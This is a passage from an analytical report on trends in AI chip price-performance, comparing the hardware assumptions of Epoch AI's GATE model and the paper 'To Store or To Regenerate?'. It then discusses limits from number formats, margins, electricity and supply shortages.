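Gundlach and colleagues use the same method to estimate the effect of competition, dividing the price decline for all models by the decline for downloadable ones. The result is about 1.2-fold a year for GPQA-Diamond but 2.5-fold for AIME, a mathematics contest. Estimates this far apart suggest that the method can't measure margins precisely.

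### Two models' hardware settings

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, starts from the H100, which at $30,000 provides roughly 1e18 FLOP a year per dollar. An appendix uses a price of $40,000, which gives 8e17, or 1e18 after rounding. Users can choose any value from 1e17 to 1e19, so the H100's price is a minor source of uncertainty in the model.

The initial growth rate in *GATE* is 27.5% a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to annual growth of 32% and a doubling time of 2.5 years. Cotra assumed the same doubling time.

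Unlike Cotra, *GATE* makes growth depend on research spending and on how far hardware has already improved:

growth rate = θ × H^(−0.077) × (R&D spending)^0.14 × (share of the distance to the limit that remains)

H is hardware efficiency in FLOP per year per dollar, θ is a constant, and the distance to the limit is measured in logarithms. The default limit on H is 1e23, or 100,000 times the starting value. With constant R&D spending, a tenfold improvement in H cuts the growth rate by a third, partly because progress gets harder and partly because the limit is closer.

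The starting value is the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but the limit comes from an estimate of the most energy-efficient 4-bit arithmetic possible. *GATE*'s own 16-bit estimate would put the limit near 1e22, so the default 4-bit limit includes a one-time gain of about tenfold from shorter numbers. This gain falls within the range users can choose.

*GATE* also assumes that 30% of chips fail each year, based on a supercomputer whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. Cottier and colleagues instead ignore failures.

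Rapid expansion has a much larger effect in *GATE* than any of these settings. By default, adding chips equal to 50% of the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times their normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times. The developers based these penalties on the time it takes to build chip factories and on their own judgment, not on recorded prices. The penalties look too high, since the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6× in a year while the H100's estimated price has fallen. The H100's price may also include a scarcity premium, which the model would then count twice.

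*To Store or To Regenerate?* estimates when generating an AI image again will become cheaper than keeping it on disk. It starts from a B200 price of $40,000, or about $18 per trillion FLOP/s of 16-bit speed, and assumes that each chip lasts three years and runs at 40% of peak. It also assumes that the price per FLOP/s falls 30% a year until 2045, a 1,250-fold improvement, while disk prices fall 10% a year.

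In 2046, regenerating an image from its prompt becomes cheaper than storing it for five years. This date depends heavily on the hardware trend. If the 30% were a gain in speed per dollar instead of a fall in price, computing per dollar would improve only 190-fold by 2045, and the date would move to about 2059. With the paper's faster trend for the shortest number formats, it would be about 2038. The paper's main recommendation is to store a compressed intermediate version of each image instead of the finished image. This is safer because it is already cheaper and doesn't depend on a forecast.

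### Why might past trends not continue?

Past growth includes gains from shorter number formats, which will run out. *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives annual growth rates of 69% for the shortest available format and 43% for 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, the higher rate produces a 190-fold gain, about five times the gain from the lower rate. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at most double the speed.

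Changes in profit margins can also alter the trend without any change in technology. If NVIDIA's gross margin fell from 75% to 50% over five years, its prices would halve at the same production cost. Speed per dollar would then grow about 15% a year faster than the chips improved. A forecast extending that five-year trend would be too high, because the extra growth would end when margins stopped falling. Rising margins would have the opposite effect.

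Electricity may limit AI companies before money does. Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for the largest training runs grew 2.2× a year. Google's Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts in 2023, and at that pace the largest run would need a gigawatt in 2028. The ten largest power plants in the United States produce three to seven gigawatts each, so by about 2030 the largest run would need the entire output of one of them.

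A company that has run out of power needs more operations per joule, which cheaper chips alone don't provide. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?*, the energy per trillion 16-bit operations fell from 14.1 joules on the P100 to 1.28 on the A100 and 0.44 on the B200. Most of that gain came with the A100, which had tensor cores, unlike the P100. Since then, operations per joule have grown about 30% a year, and with a fixed power supply, compute could grow no faster than that.

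Supply shortages can also interrupt the trend. A new chip factory takes about two years to build, and demand from AI companies has already put upward pressure on memory prices. In a shortage, speed per dollar can stay flat or fall even as chips improve.

For these reasons, a forecast should use a range of growth rates and let the range widen over time. Over ten years, the 28% annual growth between the V100 and the B200 gives a 12-fold gain, while the 49% for all chips sold since 2023 gives a 54-fold gain. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of Epoch AI's 2022 study, who thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single fixed doubling time.
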